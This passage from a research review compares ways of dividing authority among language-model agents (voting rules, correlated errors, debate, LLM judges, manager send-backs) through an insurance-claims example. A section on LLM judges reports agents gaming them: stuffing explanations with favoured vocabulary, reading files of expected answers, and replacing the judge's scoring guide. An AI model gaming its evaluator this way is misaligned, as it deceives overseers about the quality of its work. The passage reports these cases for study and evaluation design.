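On BBH, accuracy rose from 21.7 to 75.0 per cent between the first two columns, although almost no authority had moved to the decentralised system. A jump that large seems more likely to come from the centralised system failing to handle undivided requests than from central control itself.

The middle two columns are the better guide to authority. With small pieces, the decentralised system did better in three cases, worse in two and the same in one. With larger pieces, it did better only on BBH and worse in the other five cases, though by only 0.2 points in one of them. Delegating a narrow question may therefore be safer than delegating a broad one. Peng and colleagues also found that results varied more between runs when the pieces were larger, which they attribute to the extra choices left to whichever system received the work.

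Even in this comparison, the two systems are separate programs that differ in how they select agents and use past experience, as well as in where authority sits. In a fairer test, the insurer would change only who decides on a disputed price and keep the agents, the documents and the division of work the same.

### Moving checks without moving decisions

*Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?* (Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee, ICAIR conference, 2025) reports a smaller comparison using 50 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. One agent classified each question, a second found information and drafted an answer, and a third summarised it.

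The "centralised" version checked quality once, at the end. The "distributed" version checked each agent's output as soon as the agent finished, and the agent retried or stopped if its output failed. The "hybrid" version could skip checks when the system was confident in the information it had found.

| Measure | Centralised | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per question | 22.0 | 102.4 | 20.9 |
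| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Task completion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Relevance of the answer | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Transparency | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The distributed version took almost five times as long to produce very similar answers. It scored higher on transparency, which measured how clearly the agents explained their reasoning and use of tools.

But the main thing Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee moved was the checking. The same three agents did the same jobs in every version, and none of them gained the right to choose a different plan or overrule another agent's answer. A failed check could stop the work, so some authority did move with it, but the experiment says little about who should make the decision itself. (A later section covers a paired test of whether a manager agent should be able to reject another agent's work.)

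The quality scores are also weak evidence. A language model assigned them, even though SQuAD supplies reference answers, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 on 50 questions could easily be chance. The runtime result is more useful. If the insurer's agents check and repeat their own work at every step, customers could wait much longer for a settlement that is no better.

### Whether several agents help at all

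All these comparisons assume a team or use a single agent only as a baseline. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) examines where a team's apparent advantage comes from. One of its tests used DyLAN, a system that has several agents interact and scores each agent's importance to the result. In one version the agents had expert roles suited to the task, and in another they were all generic assistants.

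The generic assistants scored 54.4 per cent and the experts 53.4 per cent. The first agent also tended to get higher importance scores, whatever its role. The paper concludes that the benefit attributed to expert collaboration comes from the extra computation of having several agents attempt the same question.

A one-point difference is too small to show that generic roles are better, but it makes it hard to attribute the system's success to the experts' job titles. A title such as "plumbing expert" is a shallow kind of specialisation, though, because it doesn't give an agent new facts the way the plumber's letter would. The test provides no evidence about agents that hold different documents or tools.

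Repeated attempts also cannot explain the large gain on financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' study, where the single agent had the same token budget as the team. That gain probably came from dividing a broad search into separate investigations. The insurer's trial of a coordinator and three agents would therefore be fair only if it included a single agent with the same documents, tools and total budget. The insurer should also test having that agent answer several times, with a rule for choosing among its answers, since this could capture the benefit of repeated attempts without having to decide which agent is in charge.

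## Combining several judgements into one decision

An insurer that collects several answers to one question, whether from three reviewer agents or from one agent asked three times, needs a rule for combining them into one decision. The rule determines who can cause or stop a payment, so choosing it assigns authority even when every reviewer has the same job.

| Rule | What it takes to pay a claim | Who can stop payment alone |
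|---|---|---|
| Everyone must approve | Approval from every reviewer | Any reviewer |
| Anyone may approve | Approval from one reviewer | Nobody |
| Majority vote | Approval from more than half | Nobody |
| Consensus after discussion | Enough agreement once the reviewers have talked | Any reviewer, if the rule requires unanimity |
| Single judge | Approval from a judge who has read the reviewers' opinions | The judge |

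### Two approvals or one

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares the first two rules. In its model, reviewers sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a first reviewer and then a second approve it. In a polyarchy, a second reviewer can still approve a project that the first rejected. If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 2*p* − *p*².

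Suppose the insurer's two reviewers judge claims independently, and each approves a valid claim with probability 0.9 and an invalid one with probability 0.2. If both must approve, the insurer pays 81% of valid claims and 4% of invalid ones. If either approval is enough, it pays 99% of valid claims and 36% of invalid ones. Requiring both approvals therefore blocks 96% of invalid claims but also rejects 19% of valid ones.

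The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 18 per cent of valid claims and 32 per cent of invalid ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that the choice depends on whether these mixed cases are worth accepting on average. Let *a* be the share of claims that are valid, *R* the cost of refusing a valid claim, and *W* the cost of paying an invalid one. One approval should be enough when

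*a* × 0.18 × *R* > (1 − *a*) × 0.32 × *W*.

If 90 per cent of claims are valid and a wrongful payment costs 4,000 euros, the switch comes when a wrongful refusal costs about 790 euros in complaints, legal fees and lost customers. The table gives the insurer's losses per thousand claims on either side of that figure.

| Rule | Valid claims paid | Invalid claims paid | Loss if a wrongful refusal costs 400 euros | Loss if it costs 2,000 euros |
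|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 116,000 | 260,000 |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% | 84,400 | 358,000 |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% | 147,600 | 162,000 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 51,680 | 92,000 |

A single reviewer's losses are always halfway between those of the two-reviewer rules. Adding a second reviewer therefore reduces losses under the better rule and increases them under the other, before counting the cost of the extra review. If a wrongful refusal costs an insurer 2,000 euros, adding a second approval to be safe increases its losses by 98,000 euros per thousand claims.

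In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended the analysis to committees in which *k* of *n* members must approve. With three reviewers and the same error rates, requiring two approvals is best when a wrongful refusal costs between about 176 and 6,320 euros. Below that range all three reviewers should have to approve, and above it one approval should be enough. A majority is therefore a sensible default here, but this depends on the costs and the mix of claims. If nearly every claim is valid, the insurer should require fewer approvals.

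The rules also differ in how much reviewing they need. If both reviewers must approve, the second reads only the claims the first passed, which is 83 per cent of claims in this example. If one approval is enough, the second reads only the 17 per cent the first refused. A two-of-three rule needs about 2.2 reviews per claim if the third reviewer reads only the claims on which the first two disagree.

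These calculations hold the reviewers' standards fixed, but people may change their standards to suit the rule. In the earlier paper, reviewers who choose their own standards are stricter when one approval is enough and more lenient when another reviewer must also approve. This can change which rule is better. In one version of the model, where a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, the polyarchy does better when fewer than half the projects are good, which roughly reverses the result for fixed standards. The insurer should therefore measure the 0.9 and the 0.2 again after telling its reviewer agents about a new rule.

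### When approval is a right

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for enforcing constraints on agents while they run, applies the same two rules to workflows that serve several principals. Under "all-of" authority, every relevant principal must approve, so a purchase might need approval from the requester, the manager and the finance department. Under "any-of" authority, one qualified principal is enough, so any senior clinician might be able to authorise an emergency exception. All-of is the default. A designer who wants any-of must declare it and specify who qualifies, because otherwise an agent could act on one principal's approval when it needed three.

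For example, if a second insurer carries half the risk on the kitchen, a settlement might need both insurers' approval, but any duty manager might be allowed to send a plumber at two in the morning.

The arithmetic is the same as in Sah and Stiglitz, but the reason for the second approval may be different. Their second reviewer is there to catch mistakes, so an organisation can drop the second review if it costs more than it saves. The second insurer has a right to refuse because its own money is at stake, and the first insurer can't remove that right by showing that mixed cases are usually worth paying. All-of still has a price. If four principals each approve 95 per cent of valid claims independently, the customer gets paid only 81 per cent of the time. Besanson's simulated procurement task compares methods of enforcing constraints, so it gives no evidence about which composition rule leads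 to better decisions. (Counting who must take part in an action is a related problem, which a later section covers.)

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The standard argument for voting dates from 1785. As *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains, Condorcet considered a choice between two options, decided by majority, with simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. In the usual version, each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and the voters err independently. A majority of an odd number *n* of voters is then right with probability

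∑ C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>,

where the sum runs over every *k* greater than *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*. This probability rises with *n* and approaches certainty.

If each reviewer is independently right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. The probability rises to 0.901 with nine reviewers and 0.983 with twenty-five. But if each reviewer is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three lowers the probability to 0.352.

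Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and say it leads to the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. Under assumptions they consider more defensible, they prove that large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

Adding reviewers can't correct an error they all make. Suppose an important document, such as the plumber's warning letter, is missing from 10 per cent of files, and every reviewer gets those claims wrong. On the other claims, each reviewer errs independently and is right about 78 per cent of the time, which keeps individual accuracy at 70 per cent overall. A majority vote of nine reviewers is then right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if all their errors were independent. No number of reviewers can raise accuracy above 90 per cent, so finding the missing documents would help much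 more than adding another reviewer.

### How often language models fail together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two reviewers. If they wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

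For the insurer's reviewers, the probability that both approve an invalid claim is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In tests of 15 open-weight models, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' errors. At that level, the rule requiring both approvals pays 8 per cent of invalid claims, twice as many as if the errors were independent. Correlation also makes the reviewers disagree less often, so both two-reviewer rules perform more like a single reviewer. If the correlation is the same for valid and invalid claims, it changes how much the second reviewer adds but not which rule is better.

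Using a second reviewer from a different supplier may help less than one would expect. Gorbett and colleagues also tested probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the pairs still accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims together, compared with 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs. With another type, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as their diversity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a striking case in which two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the test questions that both got wrong. The study also found that more accurate models tend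 to have more correlated errors, so better reviewers may be less independent.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. He took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

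*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)φ),

which gives 2.18 for the nine judges. However many similar judges the panel added, the figure could not exceed about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0 per cent of the time, but would have been right about 94 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent. The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors.

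The panel did have some value. Its average member was right about 67.5 per cent of the time, so voting protected against choosing a poor judge. An insurer needs claims with known answers to find out which judge is best, and without them a vote may be the safer choice. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time, which is well above 72 per cent but still too low to pay every unanimously approved claim without another check. Kohli chose many sentences on which people disagree, so the panel might do better on clearer questions.

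A test closer to insurance had a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting often failed to select it. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

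Chen (2026) explains in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if every model gets the same share β of questions wrong, no rule that selects one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. This limit applies to votes, routers (programs that choose which model should answer) and systems that try a cheap model before an expensive one. Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine β. Among 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all were wrong on 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics questions, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent estimate rests on only 17 questions, so it could be quite inaccurate.

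The other obstacle is knowing which model to trust. On a harder set of mixed questions, Chen's best single model scored 85 per cent, while the best possible score from selecting among 15 models was 97 per cent, so a good selection rule could gain up to 12 points. On an easier mix, where the possible gain was about 4 points, none of the four routers he tried gained much, and some did worse than always using the best model. He concludes that combining models rarely beats using the best one without a strong signal about which model to trust for each question.

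The insurer can look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a statement and its opposite. If two reviewers each accept both "the leak was sudden" and "the leak was not sudden", they must share an error. This check misses cases where both reviewers accept the false statement and reject the true one.

### Voting, consensus and debate

Discussion might let reviewers correct one another before they decide. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a debate among five agents with a simple vote on their first answers, across seven sets of questions. The table gives average percentage scores for two small models.

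| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, no discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate, everyone reads everyone | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Two rounds, one central agent combines the answers | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Debate usually beat a single agent, but voting without discussion did better on average. Having one agent read the others' answers and write a combined one did worst. This is some evidence against using a single judge, although both models tested are small and date from 2024.

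Choi and colleagues also explain mathematically why debate might add nothing. In their model, each agent has a degree of belief in every possible answer, which rises each time another agent gives that answer. Suppose five agents all begin with a 60 per cent belief in the right answer. On average, three of the five give that answer, so reading one another's answers leaves their average belief at 60 per cent. Some groups move towards the right answer and others away from it, and these shifts cancel out. A majority vote on the agents' independent first answers would be right 68 per cent of the time.

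The proof assumes that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. That is reasonable when the agents all have the same information and none can prove its case. But a reviewer that has found the plumber's letter can show it to the others, and its message should then count for more than one vote. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence. Their main experiments are therefore weak evidence about reviewers who hold different documents, since discussion may be the only way for all of them to see the letter.

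*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules and three levels of consensus among three agents built on Llama 3. Under the voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted on the proposed answers, while under consensus they talked until enough of them agreed on one answer. With the 8B model, voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher than consensus on reasoning tasks, but consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tests.

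The first figure combines very different results across tasks. Voting led by 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 on reading comprehension, but by only 0.2 on the third reasoning test. Voting groups also talked for 3.38 rounds on average, compared with 1.42 for consensus groups, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. But longer discussion doesn't seem to explain all of it, because accuracy on one test fell slightly when voting groups had to talk for longer.

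When a passage didn't contain the answer, consensus groups did better than voting groups, and the stricter the consensus, the better they did. An insurer might therefore use a vote to choose between two explanations of a leak, but require unanimity before treating the claim file as sufficient to decide. Under a voting rule that let agents approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59 per cent of discussions ended without a decision.

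Model size may also matter. *L-MAD* (2026), which tested legal reasoning, found that consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, while voting did better with models of around 8 billion. The smaller models tended to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was wrong. If this pattern holds, discussion may have done poorly in the older experiments partly because they used small models. Having reviewers write down their answers before reading anyone else's is a simple precaution at any model size, and it raised scores by up to 3.3 per cent in Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments.

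### How much weight to give other opinions

A reviewer that reads other opinions must decide how far to trust them. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied this directly. They had seven agents judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. Each agent gave a verdict *y* (0 for true, 1 for false) and a confidence *p*. A formula then combined agent *i*'s verdict with those of the agents it could read:

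*s<sub>i</sub>* = [α*p<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − α)∑*p<sub>j</sub>y<sub>j</sub>*] / [α*p<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − α)∑*p<sub>j</sub>*].

The agent's new verdict was "false" if *s<sub>i</sub>* was at least 0.5. α sets the weight an agent gives to its own view. At 0.5, an agent's own view counts as much as that of any other equally confident agent. At 0.75, it counts three times as much, so an agent reading six others can overrule a four-to-two majority but not a five-to-one one.

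In a star network, six outer agents reported to a central hub, which decided after one round. In the other networks, the agents exchanged views for up to ten rounds, each reading between two and six others. The table shows GPT-4o's results as percentages.

| Weight on own view (α) | Star: hub's accuracy | Star: outer agents that agree with the hub | Ring, each reads two others: accuracy | Everyone reads everyone: accuracy |
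|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 63 | 70 | 74 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 77 | 73 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 82 | 75 | 82 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 85 |
| 1 | 77 | 75 | 78 | 80 |

A single GPT-4o agent scored 70 per cent. Every network did best when agents gave their own view extra weight without ignoring the others. A three-level hierarchy, in which intermediate agents summarised for the top agent, peaked at 78 per cent, below the star network.

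The networks without a hub were more accurate when each agent could read more of the others, and they reached agreement sooner. At a weight of 0.75, agents that read everyone took 3.4 rounds on average, compared with 5.1 in the ring. But denser networks and lower self-reliance produced more wrong verdicts with high confidence. Those are the worst errors for an insurer that sends only doubtful claims to its manager, because the manager would not see them.

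The results for the star need some caution because its outer agents' accuracy also rose, from 65 per cent at a weight of 0 to 77 per cent at 0.75. These agents judged each claim once without seeing any other opinion, so the hub's weighting should not have affected them. Something else must have varied between the runs, and it may account for part of the hub's improvement. Han and colleagues report only that standard errors were below nine percentage points, a limit that is large compared with many of the differences in the table.

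They also gave the hub and the outer agents different models. Accuracy was 82 per cent with GPT-4o as the hub and a mixture of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as the outer agents, and 77 per cent with GPT-3.5 as the hub of a similar mixture. The GPT-3.5 hub agreed with 81 per cent of verdicts from GPT-3.5 agents and 69 per cent of verdicts from GPT-4o agents, although the GPT-4o agents were more accurate.

Han and colleagues interpret this as a hub favouring opinions that resemble its own reasoning. Correlated errors could produce the same pattern, because two copies of GPT-3.5 would often agree without reading each other's answers. Either way, adding one strong reviewer to a panel is a poor remedy for a weak judge. In the experiment described in the previous section, strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator, so where to put the best model may depend on whether the central agent has to judge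 the work or mostly assemble it.

### Letting a language model have the last word

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) argues that a language model should not be the final judge. Wahi ran systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and a judge model scored the results. He proposes that the judge advise and that fixed checks in ordinary code make the decision, so the judge can never override a failed check.

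Some of his evidence concerns bad assessments by the judge. One program leaked memory until it crashed under sustained load. A human expert gave it one out of five for robustness, but the judge gave it four. In a contract review, an agent correctly identified an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed it for not mentioning a stray semicolon.

Rewriting the judge's instructions didn't fix this. Over four rounds of changes, exact agreement with reference scores for 54 code directories never rose above the original 46.3 per cent. It reached 51.9 per cent only when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score. That is only three more directories than at the start, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54, so the result is suggestive at best.

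A judge's weaknesses matter more when another system is trying to satisfy it. One optimiser learned to fill its explanations with the judge's preferred vocabulary. Its score for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, with no improvement in finding defects. In another case, agents found files containing the expected answers and scored 100 per cent on a test where they scored 68.1 per cent without access to those files. The insurer could face a milder version of this if repair firms learned which phrases in an estimate win the reviewer's approval, or if an assessor agent kept revising a proposal until it passed. (The next section covers the right to force such revisions.)

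Across about fifty rounds of optimisation, Wahi's fixed gates rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had the judge's approval but lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent, so the gates caught errors the judge missed. Wahi did not run the same work with the judge in charge, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Several of Wahi's eleven types of failure had little to do with the judge. In one, an optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so ordinary code gave everything a score of three. Those threes happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, so a fixed selection rule promoted the broken version. In another, a fixed word-overlap rule rejected correct answers that left out boilerplate. These cases support Wahi's warning about trusting a score, but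 they also show that code can make the wrong final decision.

### Decisions with no fixed check

Many decisions, such as whether the plumber's letter amounts to a warning, can't be made with a fixed check. Wahi accepts this and says that language models are the only scalable option for judging meaning. He lists no fixed remedy for three of the eleven failures he describes, including the judge that gave more weight to a semicolon than to a three-year term.

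His own system also relies on a judge more than the slogan suggests. The gate that reverses a harmful change mechanically compares pass rates before and after the change. But on the two sets of free-form contract tasks, a language model decides whether each case passes, so the code's final decision depends on the model's judgements.

Fixed checks still work well as vetoes. If the payment code blocks any claim for which the policy had lapsed, it works like a second reviewer who must also approve each claim. Suppose such checks catch a quarter of the invalid claims that a reviewer agent passes and never block a valid one. The insurer then pays 15 per cent of invalid claims instead of 20, and still pays 90 per cent of valid ones. As in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, though, a check that comes after approval cannot reverse the refusal of a valid claim. The insurer would need a separate rule for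 refusals, such as letting a refusal take effect only if it cites a clause and a document that are both in the file.

After those checks, somebody still has to decide whether the policy covers the damage. The fair way to choose among the available deciders, such as the best single model, a vote or the claims manager, is to compare their error rates. The insurer could estimate these by adding old claims whose outcomes are known to the daily work, without marking them as tests. This would also show how often its reviewers are wrong on the same claims. Wahi also suggests including a few test cases that no honest reviewer could pass. A reviewer that gets everything right, including those, has probably found the answers.

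## Letting a manager agent send work back

Send-back authority is the right to reject another agent's work and require that agent to revise it. A reviewer that finds a fault in a proposal can use this authority to return it to the assessor with instructions to fix it. This differs from a veto, which ends the matter, and from a comment, which the assessor can ignore. Many frameworks for building agent teams give send-back authority to a manager agent by default, usually one that also plans and assigns the work.

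Suppose the assessor proposes to pay 4,000 euros for a sudden leak, and the reviewer returns the proposal because it doesn't mention the plumber's letter. The assessor might reread the letter and change its conclusion. Or it might keep the conclusion and add that the leak "may" have been sudden.

### Why command might sharpen work, or blur it

Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam (2023), in *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation*, simulated teams whose members had to find a good option and also make compatible choices. A member who picks an option worth *v* receives

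*v*[1 − χ(1 − *F*)],

where *F* is the share of the other members who pick the same option and χ is the importance of matching. If χ is 0.5, the best option, worth 1, pays only 0.5 to a member who picks it alone. An option worth 0.8 pays the full 0.8 if everybody picks it.

Members learned from their own results and from each other's beliefs. In flat teams, members all influenced one another equally and often kept exploring when they should have settled on a good option they had already tried. In hierarchical teams, the leader influenced the others but ignored their views. These teams settled sooner on options that were good but not always the best, even though the leader knew no more than anyone else.

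The main test of send-back authority is *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, an experiment by Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand. They infer from Koçak and colleagues' model that a manager who can force revisions should get clearer writing. That is a considerable stretch, because Koçak and colleagues deliberately left command out of the model, so its leader shapes beliefs but cannot reject anything.

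Research on language models suggests the opposite. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and they often give way to authoritative corrections, a tendency known as sycophancy. Repeated criticism can also push them towards safe, hedged text. On this view, an agent told to revise its work will comply without reconsidering it.

The two predictions conflict only about clarity. Both imply that a flat team should write more useful reports. In the first prediction, this is because a strong leader may make the team settle too early.

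### The laptop experiment

Agachan and colleagues had teams of agents write business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using Amazon listings and customer reviews. Each team had a researcher that collected the specifications and reviews, an analyst that looked for patterns and causes, a writer that produced the report, a critic that checked it, and a manager that directed the work. For every laptop, one flat team and one hierarchical team each wrote a report. The experimenters assigned five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to the roles at random, but gave both teams in a pair the same model in each role.

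The flat team's manager passed work forward and could comment on it, but its instructions barred it from rejecting anything. The hierarchical team's manager could send work back to any worker, at most twice per report, with an order stating what to fix. A worker that ignored the order would have faced no penalty. The workers' instructions, tools and data were the same in both teams.

This is a much narrower difference than in most comparisons of agent teams, and Agachan and colleagues describe it as a single authority link. But the teams also differed in other ways. The hierarchical manager read everything the team had written, while the flat manager read only the latest output. The hierarchical manager also had more freedom over the order of work, and the analyst has no recorded turn in six of that team's 43 runs. Most importantly, the flat team stopped after the critic commented, so its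 writer never used the comments. The experiment therefore compares an unrevised report with one that a manager could order the writer to revise. It can't show whether revision would have had the same effect if the writer had been free to decline.

Five language models scored every report from 1 to 5. The writing clarity score combined structure, coherence and conciseness, and the utility score combined practical recommendations, analysis of causes and strategic depth. In the table, *d* is the absolute value of the average difference within pairs, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

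| Measure | Flat | Hierarchical | *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 | 0.42 | 0.009 |
| Writing clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 | 0.34 | 0.030 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 | 3.30 | 5.03 | 0.61 | below 0.001 |
| Words per report | 1,036 | 1,046 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The hierarchical reports contained 53 per cent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", though they were almost the same length. They also took 51.5 per cent more tokens and about a third more time to produce. The difference in clarity came mainly from conciseness, and the difference in utility mainly from strategic depth.

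Each quality gap was less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The experiment is therefore better evidence that send-back authority wasn't worth using than that it did serious damage.

### Tracing the loss to revision

Agachan and colleagues argue that the harm came from revision rather than from having a manager. The hierarchical writer's first drafts resembled the flat reports in length, variety of vocabulary and hedging (3.57 hedging words per thousand, against 3.30). In the 31 runs with a second draft, hedging rose from 3.50 to 5.45 words per thousand, and the text grew by 38 words on average. About 88 per cent of a typical revised draft repeated the previous draft, and none of the 34 revisions was a substantial rewrite. The writer seems to have complied with revision requests by softening its claims and adding qualifications.

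This is the best evidence in the study because the laptop, the model and the role stay the same between drafts. But it concerns only the text. Agachan and colleagues report no quality scores for the first drafts, so they haven't shown directly that revision made the reports worse. Having the judges score all 43 first drafts would cost roughly 11 dollars, at their estimated cost of about 25 cents per report.

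In 11 runs the manager never sent anything back. Those reports scored slightly higher than their flat counterparts on clarity and utility, though not significantly. That fits the argument, but the manager chose when to intervene, so these may have been the easy laptops. The 11 reports also contained 45 per cent more hedging than the flat ones. That gap could easily be chance in so small a group, but it somewhat weakens the claim that all the hedging came from revision.

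The number of send-backs is even weaker evidence. Each one was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity, but poor drafts are probably sent back more often. The drop halves when three runs are excluded in which the manager asked for a third revision and the limit blocked it. Utility, which differed more clearly between the teams, had no significant relationship with the number of send-backs (*p* = 0.18). Revision therefore explains the hedging and padding better than the shallower strategy.

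The first drafts also bear on whether an agent works less when another agent can overrule it, which the economic models left open. The writer's drafts were about as long and as varied when the manager could reject them as when it couldn't. But the writer had the same instructions in both teams, so it may not have known about the manager's power until it received an order.

### How much the scores can support

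The five judges agreed poorly, partly because GPT-5.4 marked more harshly than the others. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, they scored 0.08 to 0.17 for clarity and 0.22 to 0.30 for utility. The difference in harshness matters less when the same judge scores both reports in a pair. All five judges favoured the flat teams on utility, and that result holds if any one of them is removed. The clarity result becomes non-significant if any one of three judges is removed.

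Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written which. They preferred the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 comparisons that were not ties. One rater chose it in 14 of 20 comparisons and the other in 7 of 19, so the results don't show which team's reports human readers prefer.

The judges were the same five models that wrote the reports, and they may all score hedged writing lower than a human reader would. None of their scoring scales rewarded appropriate doubt. The original pool contained only about ten reviews per laptop, so hedging with "may" was probably justified in some cases.

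The experiment also covered only short reports on one kind of product, with one set of instructions for the manager. Of the 86 reports, 85 already matched the listing on every fact that a program could check, such as memory and price. The manager had almost no factual errors to catch, so the experiment provides little evidence about send-backs when the work contains mistakes that a manager can identify.

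### Flat against hierarchical

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of agents organised like a company on questions with short, known answers. Executives planned the work, other agents drafted and reviewed it, and a final layer settled the answer and checked its format. This hierarchy beat a flat team in seven of nine combinations of model and test. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions whose answers aren't in the accompanying passage, the hierarchy raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 31 to 63 per cent and cut its token use by 75 per cent. The flat team did better with two of the three models on a test of reasoning about long stories.

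The lower cost does not contradict the laptop experiment, because the two experiments used "flat" to mean different things. In this one, seven agents discussed each question as equals for up to three rounds, which uses a lot of tokens.

The gain on SQuAD 2.0 also doesn't seem to come mainly from returning drafts, because tighter limits on the hierarchy's discussion made little difference to its scores. The final layer is a more likely source. The test scores an answer by the words it shares with the reference answer, so a correct but wordy reply loses marks. In their standard setting, the hierarchical teams also declined to answer 19 to 37 per cent of the unanswerable questions, while the flat teams declined at most 3 per cent. Wang and colleagues compared whole frameworks, so they cannot separate these effects from the effect of the reviewer's right to demand changes.

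Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) favour flat teams over hierarchical ones in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*. In their experiments, flat teams debated and then took a majority vote, while the leader of a hierarchical team issued instructions and made the final decision, even against the majority. With four small models, flat teams scored 5.3 percentage points higher on average, although the difference was significant on only two of four tests, both of commonsense reasoning. The paper's table of scores implies a larger average difference of about eight points. Voting may explain much of this difference, since it also beat a single central agent in Choi and colleagues' debate experiments. The leader had no separate right to send work back, so the study offers only indirect evidence on send-back authority.

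Agachan and colleagues suggest that hierarchy helps when answers are easy to check and hurts on open-ended or social questions. This doesn't fit Muralidharan and colleagues' results well, because all four of their tests had answer keys. It fits better if "easy to check" means that the reviewer can check an answer during the work, not that an experimenter can mark it afterwards. A reviewer of a reading-comprehension answer can look in the passage, but a leader facing a commonsense question usually has only its own judgment to go on.

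### An inspector whose objections were mostly wrong

*LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026) examines a reviewer that can sometimes check the work it is given. A creator agent wrote code that predicts how rubber, brain tissue or pig skin responds to force. An inspector agent read the code and judged it against nine physical constraints, such as the rule that a material at rest must be free of stress. If it found a violation, it returned the code with its reasons. Separate programs then tested the models numerically. The table shows the share of approved models that passed every test.

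| Set-up | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator alone | 90% | 47% |
| Creator and inspector | 95% | 60% |
| Creator and inspector with access to the tests | 93% | 83% |

Each figure covers about 120 models, so the inspector's five-point gain with Opus amounts to about six models and could be due to chance. The gain for Kimi with access to the tests is much more convincing.

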